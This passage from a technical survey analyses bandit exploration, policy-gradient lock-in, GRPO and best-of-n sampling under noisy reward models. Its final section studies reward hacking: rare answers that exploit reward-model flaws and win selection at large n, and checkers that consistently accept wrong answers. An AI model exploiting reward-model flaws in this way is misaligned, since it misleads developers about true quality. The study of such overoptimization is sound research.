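where the sum runs over all rounds and c is a small constant. Each term has a concrete meaning:

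- m is the cost of pulling every arm once.
- T·δ is the cost of using arms that are nearly but not quite the best. The proof allows a shortfall of up to 4δ in every round.
- m·(1 + log(1/δ)) covers bad arms that look good for a while because of a lucky streak.
- (1/δ)·Σ exp(−b_t·δ) is the leakage. If r arms are reliable, the learner picks any given arm whose average is below 1 − 3δ with probability at most exp(−b_t·δ)/r. There are at most m such arms, and r is roughly proportional to m·δ, so their combined probability is at most of order exp(−b_t·δ)/δ.
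- T·exp(−c·m·δ) covers the chance that too few arms are reliable, in which case the proof writes off the whole run.

The leakage term shows why having many good arms helps. They all have high averages, so a draw that misses the top arm usually lands on another good one.

The theorem sets δ = A·log(T)/m, capped at a small constant, and b_t = (c₁/δ)·log t with c₁ above 1. Then exp(−b_t·δ) = t^(−c₁), so the leakage sum stays finite and the bound is of order m + T/m up to logarithms. For T = 10⁶, m + T/m is 2,000 at m = 1,000 and 10,100 at either 100 or 10,000 arms. Having too few arms is a problem because the best one is likely to be noticeably short of perfect or to get an unlucky start, while having too many means that trying each one once takes too long.

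This schedule is far steeper than any that is safe with two arms. At T = 10⁶ and m = 1,000, with A and c₁ set to 1, b_t is about 72 log t. It is about 500 once the learner has pulled each arm once, and about 1,000 at the end of the run. By the test from the two-armed case, the learner may permanently abandon any arm whose average trails the leader's by more than 1/72, or about 0.014.

The theorem is consistent with Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' result that schedules above 2 log t can produce linear regret. Every schedule of this form has b_t above 8 log t, because the cap on δ is at most 1/8. But for two arms, T/m is half of T, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

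A slow schedule would be a poor choice here. Even if the learner knew all 1,000 success rates, evenly spread between 0 and 1, it would lose about 39,000 points in a million rounds using b_t = 2 log t, because hundreds of mediocre arms would each keep a small chance of being chosen. The same schedule loses 7,300 points with two arms whose success rates differ by 0.1.

At this size, though, the theorem describes how regret scales but gives no useful guarantee. If we carry the constants through the proof for a uniform prior, A has to be about 40. With 1,000 arms, δ then hits its cap of about 1/8, and the allowance of 4δ per round totals about 500,000 points, as much as a learner would lose by picking arms at random. Evidence for realistic sizes has to come from simulations.

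### What the simulations add

Overman and Bayati simulated arms with uniformly distributed success rates and rewards of 0 or 1. They ran 300 trials per setting with 5 to 400 arms over 5,000 rounds, and 60 trials per setting with 20 to 2,000 arms over 50,000 rounds. The schedule had A = 1 and c₁ = 2. They compared it with greedy and Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling draws a plausible success rate for each arm based on the rewards so far and picks the arm with the highest draw, so arms with few pulls keep getting chances.

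With 20 arms and 50,000 rounds, greedy lost 1,056 points on average, Boltzmann selection 604 and Thompson sampling 102. Keeping b_t finite, here at about 3.7 log t, avoided some of greedy's losses, but tracking uncertainty helped much more. From about 50 arms up, the curves for greedy and Boltzmann selection coincided at both run lengths. Both methods had caught up with Thompson sampling by 50 arms in the short runs and by 100 in the long ones. With 400 arms in the short runs, Boltzmann selection lost 398 points and Thompson sampling 444.

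So the schedule mattered when there were few arms but made almost no difference when there were many. But the experiments compare only one schedule with its greedy limit, and they don't show how much more slowly b_t could rise before leakage became a problem.

A separate experiment varied the tail exponent a from 0.3 to 5 over 5,000 rounds. Greedy's regret rose about ninefold with 50 arms, from 43 to 389 points, and 2.3-fold with 400 arms, from 266 to 613. A higher exponent thins the tail and makes good arms rarer, which increases regret by a larger factor when there are fewer arms.

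### Starting from a prior

With thousands of arms, much of the regret comes from having to try each one. At m = 2,000, pulling each arm once adds about 1,000 points of regret. Overman and Bayati therefore also tested versions that start with a guess at each arm's reward and count it as a few imaginary pulls. Each arm's score is the average over its imaginary and real pulls, so it has a score before the learner tries it.

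In one condition, the guess equalled the arm's true success rate. In another, it was the true rate plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. In both, the guess counted as four pulls. The table gives the average regret over 50,000 rounds.

| Rule | Accurate guesses, 2,000 arms | Noisy guesses, 20 arms | Noisy guesses, 2,000 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
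| Boltzmann selection, guesses ignored | about 2,000 | 721 | about 2,000 |
| Boltzmann selection, guesses as imaginary pulls | 77 | 588 | 174 |
| Boltzmann selection, guesses as a permanent anchor | 1,031 | 1,448 | 1,242 |
| Thompson sampling, using the guesses | 908 | 123 | 1,166 |

The accurate guesses nearly give the learner the answer, so the last column is more informative. Even a noisy ranking of 2,000 arms puts some very good ones near the top, and a few real pulls correct the errors. With 20 arms, there are fewer alternatives to an overrated arm, and Thompson sampling is much better.

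The anchored version multiplies each arm's Boltzmann weight by exp(b_t × guess). The paper calls this a KL anchor, but the KL penalty in fine-tuning uses fixed reference-model probabilities, which rewards can outweigh as b_t rises. Here the anchor grows at the same rate as the evidence. In the limit, the learner picks the arm with the highest sum of guess and average reward, so an overrated arm can keep its advantage forever.

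A learner with no information about individual arms can give them all the same optimistic guess. If that guess is 0.9 and counts as one pull, a failure lowers an arm's score to 0.45 and the learner moves to an untried arm, while a success raises it to 0.95 and the learner stays. With a guess of 0.5, the first success puts an arm above every untried one, and the greedy version can stick with it for a long time even if it is mediocre. The optimistic version had mixed results over 50,000 rounds and was clearly ahead only with 2,000 arms.

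Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, analyse greedy with imaginary pulls for a fixed number of arms, where there may be no good substitutes. They assume that the imaginary success rate is at least as high as the best arm's true rate. The regret then has two parts. The first comes from settling permanently on a worse arm, and equals T times the gap times the probability that this happens. The second comes from taking longer to drop bad arms. Adding imaginary pulls reduces the first part exponentially and increases the second. In a run of known length, it can therefore be better to accept a small risk of lock-in than to keep exploring to eliminate it.

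### How far the analogy with language models goes

Overman and Bayati suggest that their result may help explain why RLVR works without an explicit measure of uncertainty. They compare an arm to a way of answering a prompt, and a prior with a thick upper tail to a base model that often produces correct answers. They state that this is a structural analogy and that they have no theorem about GRPO.

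The comparison is reasonable on prompts that the model already solves fairly often. If half of its answers are correct, a group of eight contains at least one correct answer 99.6% of the time, and usually several. At a success rate of 2%, only 15% of groups contain one, and the remaining 85% give GRPO no reward signal. The hardest prompts, where training would add the most, therefore lack the many good options that the theorem relies on.

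The learning rule is different too. Pulling one arm of the bandit doesn't change the other arms' averages, but in fine-tuning, raising the probability of one answer lowers the probability of others, including correct ones that the model happened not to sample. The noise in the bandit's rewards is also independent across arms, so the good arms are very unlikely to all start badly. By contrast, a language model's answers come from the same parameters and often use the same methods, so an update that discourages one correct answer may discourage similar ones, which makes them less useful as substitutes.

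In the theorem, the noise is drawn anew at every pull, but a checker's errors can be consistent. If a checker always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, that answer looks like an arm with a success rate of 1. The learner would treat it as one of the best arms and would have low measured regret despite high true regret.

Base models resemble the simulations with guesses in that they assign a probability to every answer before training starts. But that probability reflects how likely the model is to write the answer, which can be very different from how likely the answer is to be correct. In the simulations, even the noisy guesses were based on the true success rate, with some error added.

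### Good arms that the learner never uses again

Within the bandit model, the theorem addresses error lock-in. Early bad luck rarely leaves the learner on a much worse arm, because it would have to affect nearly all of the good arms at once. The theorem does not rule out preference lock-in, since, as Overman and Bayati note, regret can stay small when the learner settles on one near-best arm, as long as such arms are common.

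With the steep schedule above, the learner is likely to discard many good arms. In the earlier example, an arm with a success rate of 0.99 fails once in its first ten pulls, so its average is 0.9. If another arm with the same success rate has an average of 0.99, the odds against returning to the unlucky arm are at least e^45 to 1 in every later round, since b_t is already 500 when the single pulls end. Discarding the unlucky arm adds no regret, because the other arm is equally good.

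That outcome is fine for a bandit with a single task, but a language model may still need the discarded methods on other prompts. Neither the theorem nor the reported regrets show how many good arms remain in use at the end of a run. The narrowing in solution strategies that Yu and colleagues measured after RLVR is therefore consistent with the theorem.

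## Policy gradient on a bandit

A Boltzmann learner keeps a running average reward for every arm and compares these averages at each choice. Fine-tuning uses each reward once to shift the logits and stores no averages, so the proofs about averages don't carry over. Whether a policy can abandon a good arm depends instead on how strongly each update favours the arm just sampled.

### How fast a policy commits

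Mei and colleagues measure this with the committal rate. Suppose a policy happens to sample the same arm a at every step. After t steps, the other arms together have probability 1 − π_t(a). The committal rate on a is the largest α for which t^α · (1 − π_t(a)) stays bounded. The rate is 1 if the other arms' probability shrinks like 1/t, and infinite if it shrinks exponentially.

Suppose two arms have fixed rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and the policy starts at equal probabilities with η = 1. Suppose it samples only the worse arm. Let D be the worse arm's logit minus the better arm's, so the policy chooses the better arm with probability 1/(1 + e^D).

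The sampled natural gradient divides the reward by the sampled arm's probability, which makes the update correct on average, and adds the result to that arm's logit alone:

D rises by η · 0.5 / π(worse).

Because a probability is at most 1, D grows by at least 0.5 per step, and the probability of sampling the better arm falls exponentially. It is about 0.3% after ten samples and below 10^−217 after a thousand. These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the summability test the policy may never return to the better arm. About 24% of runs never sample it.

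The plain softmax gradient raises the sampled arm's logit by η · 0.5 · (1 − π(worse)) and lowers the other by the same amount:

D rises by 2η · 0.5 · π(better).

Now the steps shrink along with the better arm's chance of being sampled. Once D is large, e^D grows by about 1 per step, so that chance is roughly 1/t. It is about 9% after ten samples and 0.1% after a thousand. These chances add up to infinity, so the policy is certain to sample the better arm again eventually.

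Mei and colleagues prove that the plain gradient has a committal rate of 1 on every arm with a positive reward, and that the natural gradient's rate is infinite. They also prove that a policy can be certain of reaching the best arm only if its committal rate on every worse arm is at most 1. This condition isn't sufficient, because a policy that never changes meets it with a rate of 0 but learns nothing.

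### Speed against certainty

With exact gradients, the ranking of the two methods reverses. In the same example, the natural gradient reaches odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the better arm after about 70 steps, and the plain gradient needs about 5,000. Mei and colleagues find the same reversal for a normalised gradient, which rescales every exact gradient to the same length so that the steps don't shrink.

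| | Plain softmax gradient | Natural gradient | Normalised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in reward with exact gradients | Falls like 1/t | Falls exponentially | Falls exponentially |
| Result with one sampled arm per step | Converges to the best arm | May settle on a worse arm | May settle on a worse arm |
| Committal rate | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

The paper proves a general version of this trade-off for methods that commit to some worse arm as fast as to the best one, provided that sampling the best arm is always the surest way to raise its probability. Such a method cannot both be certain of reaching the best arm and have some chance of converging to a single arm faster than 1/t. To converge that fast, a learner must commit quickly, and if it cannot tell the arms apart in advance, it will sometimes commit to the wrong one.

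These rewards are noise-free, which Mei and colleagues call a significant limitation. The policy in the example can still lock in, because any positive reward raises the logit of whichever arm the policy sampled.

One remedy is to run the natural gradient several times independently and keep the best policy. If a single run fails 30% of the time, four runs will all fail less than 1% of the time. The number of runs needed to reduce the failure probability to δ grows only like log(1/δ). But the developer needs a reliable way to compare the finished policies, and a reward model with fixed errors doesn't provide one.

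### What a baseline changes

A learner can subtract a number b, called a baseline, from each reward before the update. If b doesn't depend on which arm the learner sampled, subtracting it doesn't change the average update. Chung and colleagues (2021), who worked mainly with two- and three-armed bandits, showed that the baseline can still determine which policy the learner ends up with.

Mei and colleagues explain this through the committal rate. With b = 0.55 in the example, sampling the worse arm lowers its probability and sampling the better arm raises it. Because the two arms are no longer treated alike, the natural gradient avoids the trade-off. It commits only to the better arm and converges to it with certainty at an exponential rate. However, choosing such a b requires knowing a number between the best mean and the second best. If b is above 0.6, sampling any arm lowers its probability,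 and the policy never settles on an arm.

Researchers usually use a baseline to reduce the variance of the updates. Chung and colleagues found that the natural gradient's variance grows without limit even with a well-chosen baseline b, so high variance alone can't explain why the method fails without one.

### Noisy rewards and a constant step size

The plain gradient also tolerates fresh noise. Standard analyses of noisy gradient methods shrink the step size over time, because otherwise the noise keeps moving the parameters after progress has stopped. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) shows that for a softmax policy the noise shrinks without a decreasing step size. The sampled arm's logit moves by η · (1 − π) · reward, so at a probability of 99% even a very misleading reward has only a hundredth of its full effect.

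With a small constant step size, the policy provably converges to the best arm with probability one, and its expected shortfall after t steps is at most C/t. For two arms with a gap of 0.1 and rewards no larger than 1, the theorem's step size is about 0.00009. The constant C grows like 1/c², where c is roughly the lowest probability that the best arm has during the run, so a bad start can make this bound much larger.

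In their simulations with ten arms and noise of standard deviation 1, the best arm's probability started at 2% or 3% and stayed low for a long time before rising towards 1. Using the average past reward as a baseline made the delay worse. The policy was mostly sampling a worse arm, so the baseline was close to that arm's reward, and the rare samples of the best arm raised its logit by less than without a baseline.

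A later version of the paper fixes a mistake in the convergence proof. Baudry and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient Really Succeed for Bandits?*, found another problem, in the argument that regret over n rounds grows like log n. According to Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, the corrected argument probably shows regret growing like a power of log n instead.

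The 2023 theorem also assumes that no two arms have the same mean reward. Ties matter for preference lock-in because exact plain-gradient steps can change the ratio between two equally good arms' probabilities, whereas exact natural-gradient steps preserve it. The plain gradient moves each logit in proportion to its arm's probability, so if both arms beat the policy's average, the more probable one gains more. Suppose that two correct answers start at 30% and 20% and a wrong answer has the remaining 50%. With very small exact steps, which involve no noise or sampling, the split between the correct answers goes from 60:40 to about 83:17 by the time the wrong answer is down to 1%. Mei and colleagues argue that the policy eventually converges to one of the two correct answers.

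### Certain to converge, but not soon

Mei, Dai, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Small Steps No More* that the plain gradient converges to the best arm with probability one at any constant step size η, however large, again assuming fresh noise and no ties.

The key step is to show that the policy cannot sample only one arm forever. Suppose that from some round on it did. By the summability test, the other arms' probabilities would have a finite sum over all future rounds. That sum limits how far any logit can move, so the logits would stay bounded. But bounded logits keep every arm's probability above some fixed positive value, so the policy would sample the other arms again, a contradiction. The rest of the proof shows that the policy samples the best arm infinitely often and that this arm's logit outgrows the others.

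This guarantee does not bound how long convergence takes. In the example with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, set η = 10. Half of the runs sample the worse arm first, which moves D from 0 to 5 and leaves the better arm with a 0.7% chance of being sampled next. If the policy keeps sampling the worse arm, the better arm's chance soon falls to about 1/(10t), a tenth of what it is with η = 1. The sum of these chances is still infinite, but it grows very slowly. About 33% of the runs that start this way sample only the worse arm for a million rounds, and about 16% do so for a billion. With η = 1, only about one in a million does so for a million rounds.

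Every run eventually recovers, but the average loss is large at any realistic run length. A run that is stuck for a million rounds loses 100,000 points, which puts the average over all runs above 16,000. Halving the share of runs that are still stuck takes about a thousand times as many rounds. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) also notes that convergence in every run doesn't imply low expected regret, because a few very bad runs can dominate the average.

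*Small Steps No More* shows the same pattern in experiments with noisy rewards. The experiments used four arms with mean rewards from −0.4 to 0.2, with ten runs of a million steps at each of four step sizes. All the runs at η = 1 and η = 10 converged. One run at η = 100 and three at η = 1,000 were still far from the best arm at the end, but the other runs at these two step sizes ended much closer to the optimum than any run at η = 1 or η = 10. The paper leaves open why larger steps lead to longer delays. At least in the noise-free example, they do so because a larger η makes the neglected arm's chance of being chosen smaller by the same factor.

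All of these results concern the mean of the observed reward. So if a fixed reward error gives a worse arm the highest mean, the same theorem guarantees convergence to that arm.

### Why many bad arms make it harder

With two arms, Baudry and colleagues show that logarithmic regret is guaranteed when the step size η is no larger than about Δ, and that the guarantee can fail above that. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, adapts their proof to a continuous-time version of the algorithm, which approximates many small steps. For Δ = 0.1, η = 0.05 and noise of standard deviation 1, his upper bound on the loss is about 116 points in a million rounds. That is less than half of what the best algorithms lose in the long run if they don't know Δ, but choosing η this way requires knowing Δ.

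More arms change the problem. Let arm 1 be the best, and let R be the policy's current expected loss per round. On average, arm 1's logit gains on arm a's at the rate

η · [π_a · Δ_a + (π_1 − π_a) · R].

The first term always favours the best arm. The second favours whichever of the two arms is currently more probable, and R is large when there are many bad arms. Suppose the best arm has probability 4%, a second arm that is worse by only 0.002 has 5%, and all the others are worse than the best by 1. The first term is then 0.0001 and the second is −0.0091, so the best arm falls further behind. This cannot happen with only two arms, because R is then small enough for the sum to stay positive.

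Lattimore builds his lower bound on this effect. The bad arms lose probability quickly, and the two good arms gain it. Early on, any difference between the good arms' logits grows exponentially, whether it comes from the true gap or from noise. In his approximation, the gap contributes an amount proportional to 2Δ, and the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation proportional to √η. With Δ = 0.002 and η = 0.01, the standard deviation of the noise is 25 times the gap's contribution, and the worse of the two arms gets ahead about 48% of the time. Reducing this to about 2% requires η = Δ², or 0.000004.

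Once the bad arms are negligible, the policy faces a two-armed problem from a very bad starting point and is unlikely to recover within the run. Lattimore proves that regret is linear in n if η is between a constant times Δ² and a constant divided by the number of arms, and the number of arms is at least of order log(n/Δ). His simulations of the ordinary discrete algorithm show the same behaviour, but not when there are only three arms, which suggests that having many bad arms is essential.

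Regret grows linearly but slowly here. The policy has found the second-best arm and loses 0.002 per round, or at most 2,000 points in a million rounds after the bad arms are gone. In terms of reward, this is close to preference lock-in. The case with many near-best arms is more favourable because an abandoned arm has many substitutes.

### How small a step is enough

For the discrete algorithm with rewards between 0 and 1, Lattimore proves that regret is of order k · log(n) · log(k)/η if

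η ≤ Δmin² / (120 · Δmax · log(nk)),

where k is the number of arms, and Δmin and Δmax are the smallest and largest gaps between the best mean and a worse one. The proof allows several arms to tie for best.

With Δmin = 0.1, Δmax = 0.5, k = 10 and n = 10⁶, log(nk) is about 16.1, so η can be at most 0.01/967, or about 0.00001. With steps this small, the policy barely learns in a million rounds. If one arm is 0.1 below the best and eight are 0.5 below, the best arm's probability rises from 10% to only about 16%. The policy loses about 390,000 points, compared with 410,000 for choosing at random. The regret bound is also uninformative, because even without its unstated constant it is about 31 million points, and no policy could lose more than 500,000.

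The condition is sufficient but far from practical at this length, and Lattimore calls it disappointing. He thinks the logarithm might be removable but the square on Δmin probably is not, given the lower bound in continuous time. Baudry and colleagues had already shown that an η of order Δ/k is enough when all the worse arms have the same gap.

Jia and Ouyang prove that regret is also logarithmic for unequal gaps with a step size of order Δmin/k. In the example, this allows an η of about 0.009, almost 900 times larger. One part of their regret bound is then about 6,000 points for a million rounds. The other part doesn't grow with n, but it is exponential in the number of arms and is about 10¹² for these ten, so the bound is informative only after trillions of rounds. The result is consistent with Lattimore's lower bound because his construction has so many arms that a constant of this kind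 would exceed n.

The step size η must shrink as the number of arms k grows, at least to keep regret low in the long run. Baudry and colleagues show that if η is above 3·log(3)/(k − 1), which is 0.37 for ten arms, then on some bandit problem with gaps of at least 1/2, regret eventually grows at least as fast as n^(2/3).

### Raising the step size later

Lattimore's proof requires the tiny step only to keep the best arm from falling behind a worse one. An η of Δmin/4 is enough for the rest of the proof. In the example, that is 0.025, more than 2,000 times the theorem's limit. Once the best arm is well ahead, that risk is mostly gone, and Lattimore remarks that the step size could then increase dramatically.

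It is hard to know when to do this. The logits show which arm is ahead, but not whether it is the best one. A schedule would have to rely on a prediction of how the lead typically grows, which depends on the unknown gaps. *Small Steps No More* also suggests an increasing step size, perhaps proportional to log t, because small steps did better early in its experiments and large ones did better late. Neither paper proves that such a schedule works.

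Both suggestions conflict with the common practice of lowering the learning rate during training. They are closer to the bandit remedy of keeping b_t low and then raising it abruptly, which also requires knowing the gap.

### Which method PPO and GRPO resemble

Mei and colleagues describe PPO as based on the natural gradient and use their theory to explain why its results vary so much between random seeds. If PPO is close enough to the natural gradient, some runs will settle on a worse option however carefully the developer tunes them. But the theorem covers a natural gradient with no baseline and a separate logit for each arm. PPO normally subtracts a learned baseline and clips its updates, and the paper does not resolve the effect of such proximal updates.

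None of these bandit papers analyses GRPO, but its formula makes the advantages within a group add up to zero. If every answer in the group is the same, the updates therefore cancel exactly, even when the rewards are noisy. Sampling one answer over and over doesn't increase the policy's commitment to it, so the committal rate, as defined above, is 0. This rules out the way the natural gradient locks in an answer.

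GRPO can still commit to one answer through groups that contain different answers. Suppose there is one right answer with reward 1 and one wrong answer with reward 0, and each group contains eight samples. Once the wrong answer is rare, a group seldom contains more than one copy of it. The average update is then the same as that of the plain gradient with a step size √7 (about 2.6) times as large, so the wrong answer's probability falls like 1/t. In this idealised case, GRPO resembles the plain gradient more than the natural gradient.

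The calculation assumes one update per batch, no clipping and a separate logit for each answer, whereas a language model's answers share parameters. Fine-tuning also usually uses the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. This division may partly undo the shrinking of steps that protects the plain gradient, and make training behave more like the normalised method.

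## Best-of-n sampling with a noisy reward model

Best-of-n sampling keeps only the highest-scoring of n answers, so it sharpens selection in one step, whereas policy gradient training sharpens it a little with each update. Since n alone controls the sharpness, it is fairly easy to work out what sharper selection does when the scores are wrong.

### n as a measure of sharpness

Give each answer a percentile u, from 0 to 1, according to where its score falls among the model's own answers, and assume there are no ties. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n of them do, which has probability u^n. The winner's percentile therefore has density n·u^(n−1), or

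n · exp((n − 1) · log u).

This is Boltzmann selection on top of the model's own policy, with log u as the score and n − 1 as the inverse temperature. The KL distance from the original policy is the average of the log of this density over the winners. The average of log u is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The distance is 1.8 at n = 16, 3.6 at n = 100 and 10 at n = 60,000. Multiplying n by ten adds only about 2.3.

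### Gaussian error wastes samples but does no harm

Suppose the true quality of the model's answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected answer's score averages 2.50. Because quality and error have the same distribution, on average each accounts for half of a score, so the selected answer's true quality averages 1.25. At n = 100, its score averages 3.55 and its true quality averages 1.77.

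Half of the apparent gain is therefore an illusion, but the other half is real. A perfect reward model would have reached a quality of 1.77 with only 16 answers, so the error costs 84 extra draws. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If both means are zero, the expected true quality of an answer is its score multiplied by

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

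This fraction is positive no matter how large the error is, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. With this kind of error, increasing n can be very inefficient but can't lower expected quality.

### Errors that reverse the gain

A larger n does harm only if the highest scores come mostly from error. Heavy-tailed error can cause this. With Gaussian error, a score of 10 usually comes from a quality near 5 and an error near 5, a combination e^25 times as likely as average quality with an error of 10. If the error instead follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but produces far more extreme values, average quality with an error of 10 is about 20,000 times as likely as the even split. As n grows, the selected answer is then more likely to be an ordinary one with a very large error, and its expected quality falls back towards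 the model's average.

Errors concentrated in a few high-scoring answers can do more damage. In the Gaussian example, suppose one answer in a thousand exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 10, although its true quality is −2.

| n | KL | True quality, Gaussian error only | True quality with the rare exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.29 | −0.42 |
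| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.72 | −2.00 |

With the exploits, true quality peaks at about 1.43 near n = 70. At n = 1,000, the pool contains at least one exploit 63% of the time, and when it does, an exploit always has the top score. Ordinary accuracy tests would barely detect the problem. The exploits add only 0.14 to a mean squared error of 1, and someone who reads 100 random answers has a 90% chance of seeing no exploits.

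### Measuring the reversal

True quality is hard to observe, so Gao and colleagues built a setting in which they could compute it. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and called it the gold model. They used it to label 90,000 training comparisons, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better, so the labels had no random noise. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these comparisons. They used the proxies to select answers from GPT-3-era language models or to train those models.

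The gold score still rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL distance, the fitted curves were

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − c·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − c·log d),

with a and c fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The term a·d matches the Gaussian example, where quality grows roughly in proportion to d. The researchers attribute the other term mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops being useful. Larger reward models had a smaller c for both methods.

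On these curves, the gain from best-of-n returns to zero at four times the KL distance at which it peaks. If the peak is at n = 100, the gain reaches zero at about n = 5 million. For reinforcement learning, the ratio is e², or about 7.4. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL distance for the same improvement, so equal KL doesn't mean equally sharp selection across methods.

Results for individual prompts can differ a lot from the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer selected at n = 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, the selected answer was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a pothole, which scored 0.55, so the gold model also rates a wrong answer above the right one. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from another reward model, so it can't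 detect errors that the two share.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and n up to 8,192. The gold score at each proxy's best n grew roughly like the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. A 500-fold increase in data, from 600 to 300,000, raises that square root only from 2.5 to 3.6. A fit with log M itself was almost as good for the smallest proxy, so the exact form is uncertain.

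Their theory explains why data limits the useful n. If true quality is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min(KL, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Since KL is about log n − 1, there is little reason to raise n faster than the number of relevant comparisons. This is a ceiling, and the theory contains no reversal, because its reward model scores each answer at its expected quality given the data. In the Gaussian example, such a model would halve every score. Trained reward models do not reliably make this correction.

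### When the labels themselves are noisy

In a second version of the experiment, Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random, with the better answer more likely, but not certain, to win. As a result, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noise-free ones. The peak still grew with M in much the same way, although the fit was looser. Random label errors partly average out as the number of comparisons grows, so fewer of them become fixed errors in the reward model.

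Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, studied best-of-n sampling with about 10,000 comparisons and a 7-billion-parameter model. They compared labels from crowdworkers, from 13 simulated annotators whose answers they flipped 25% of the time, and from a single GPT-4 prompt. With the first two kinds of labels, the share of answers that beat those of a reference model rose with n and then fell. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, interpreted the results with 25% label noise as showing that performance declines once n exceeds 16. In simulation, best-of-1,024 sampling still won more comparisons than the starting model (45.0% versus 36.7%).

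There was no decline with the GPT-4 labels. GPT-4 was more consistent, disagreeing with its own majority vote about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for the crowdworkers. But GPT-4 also judged the final answers in that test, so any bias in its judgments counted as quality. A separate test with human judges provides better evidence. In that test, a model trained with PPO on GPT-4's labels won 50% of comparisons, while one trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43%, about the same as the starting model's 44%. Dubois and colleagues also found that flipping labels seemed enough to cause the decline, though the decline was strongest when they combined the flips with several annotators.

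### Finding the best n

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the point at which further selection starts to do harm the hacking threshold. If r(u) is the average true quality of answers at score percentile u, expected quality at a given n is the integral of r(u)·n·u^(n−1). At the threshold, its derivative is zero:

∫ r(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

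The HedgeTune algorithm solves this equation using a sample of answers whose scores and true quality are both known. People or a stronger reward model must supply the true quality values, but the developer needs them only once.

The paper also states a theorem that for any bounded true reward, expected quality changes direction at most once as n grows. This is too general. If true quality is 0 below the 50th percentile of reward-model score, 1 from there to the 99th, 0 from there to the 99.99th and 1 above that, expected quality is 0.49 at n = 1, 0.93 at n = 6, 0.06 at n = 500 and 0.99 at n = 50,000, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if true quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it. A developer who sees quality fall at n = 500 should therefore stop increasing n only if that assumption is reasonable.

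### Softer selection from the same pool

A developer can make the final choice less strict instead of reducing n. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and samples one from a Boltzmann distribution over their scores, with inverse temperature b. Setting b to 0 is equivalent to using the model without selection, and an infinite b gives ordinary best-of-n. When n is large, the output distribution is close to the optimum of KL-penalised training with penalty weight β = 1/b.

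Khalaf and colleagues show that the best b is the one at which score and true quality have zero covariance when answers are weighted as the rule weights them at that b. Raising b helps as long as higher scores go with higher quality among the answers the rule tends to pick. If they never do, the best b is 0.

In one experiment, they generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and altered the scores of only the top 5%, so that higher scores there meant lower quality. From about n = 50, soft selection with the best b gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. They also trained small proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either 0% or 25% label noise. In the runs where quality fell at large n, tuning b recovered roughly the peak quality without reducing n.

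Whether this works depends on the scale of the scores. Best-of-n uses only their order, but soft best-of-n also uses their size, so one extremely high score can dominate the choice. In the example with rare exploits, soft selection on the raw scores of a very large pool gives a true quality of at most 0.3, whatever b is, while best-of-70 gives 1.43. HedgeTune avoids this problem by converting scores to percentiles first.

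### Distrusting unusual answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit that applies to every selection method. Let ε be the reward model's root mean squared error on the model's own answers, and let C measure how far a better policy departs from the model. If the better policy gives only the top 1% of the model's answers, C is 100. For any method, there is a problem with these values on which it falls short of the better policy by at least

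¼ · √(C·ε²).

With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, because an error of 1 on 1% of the answers, with no error elsewhere, is enough to give ε = 0.1. A reward model that is accurate on average may therefore be completely wrong about the answers that selection is meant to find.

They also prove that best-of-n can come close to the limit with a well-chosen n, under a strict condition on how often the model produces good answers, but that its performance eventually degrades as n grows. Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with a χ² penalty, which averages the ratio of new to old probability instead of its logarithm. The penalised optimum weights each answer in proportion to

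max(0, score − cutoff),

so the weight grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially. With bounded scores, no answer's probability can increase by more than a fixed factor, however many answers the model draws. In the example with exploits, the best cutoff gives a quality of about 1.1, much better than soft selection on raw scores but worse than a well-chosen n. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while this method's accuracy levelled off.

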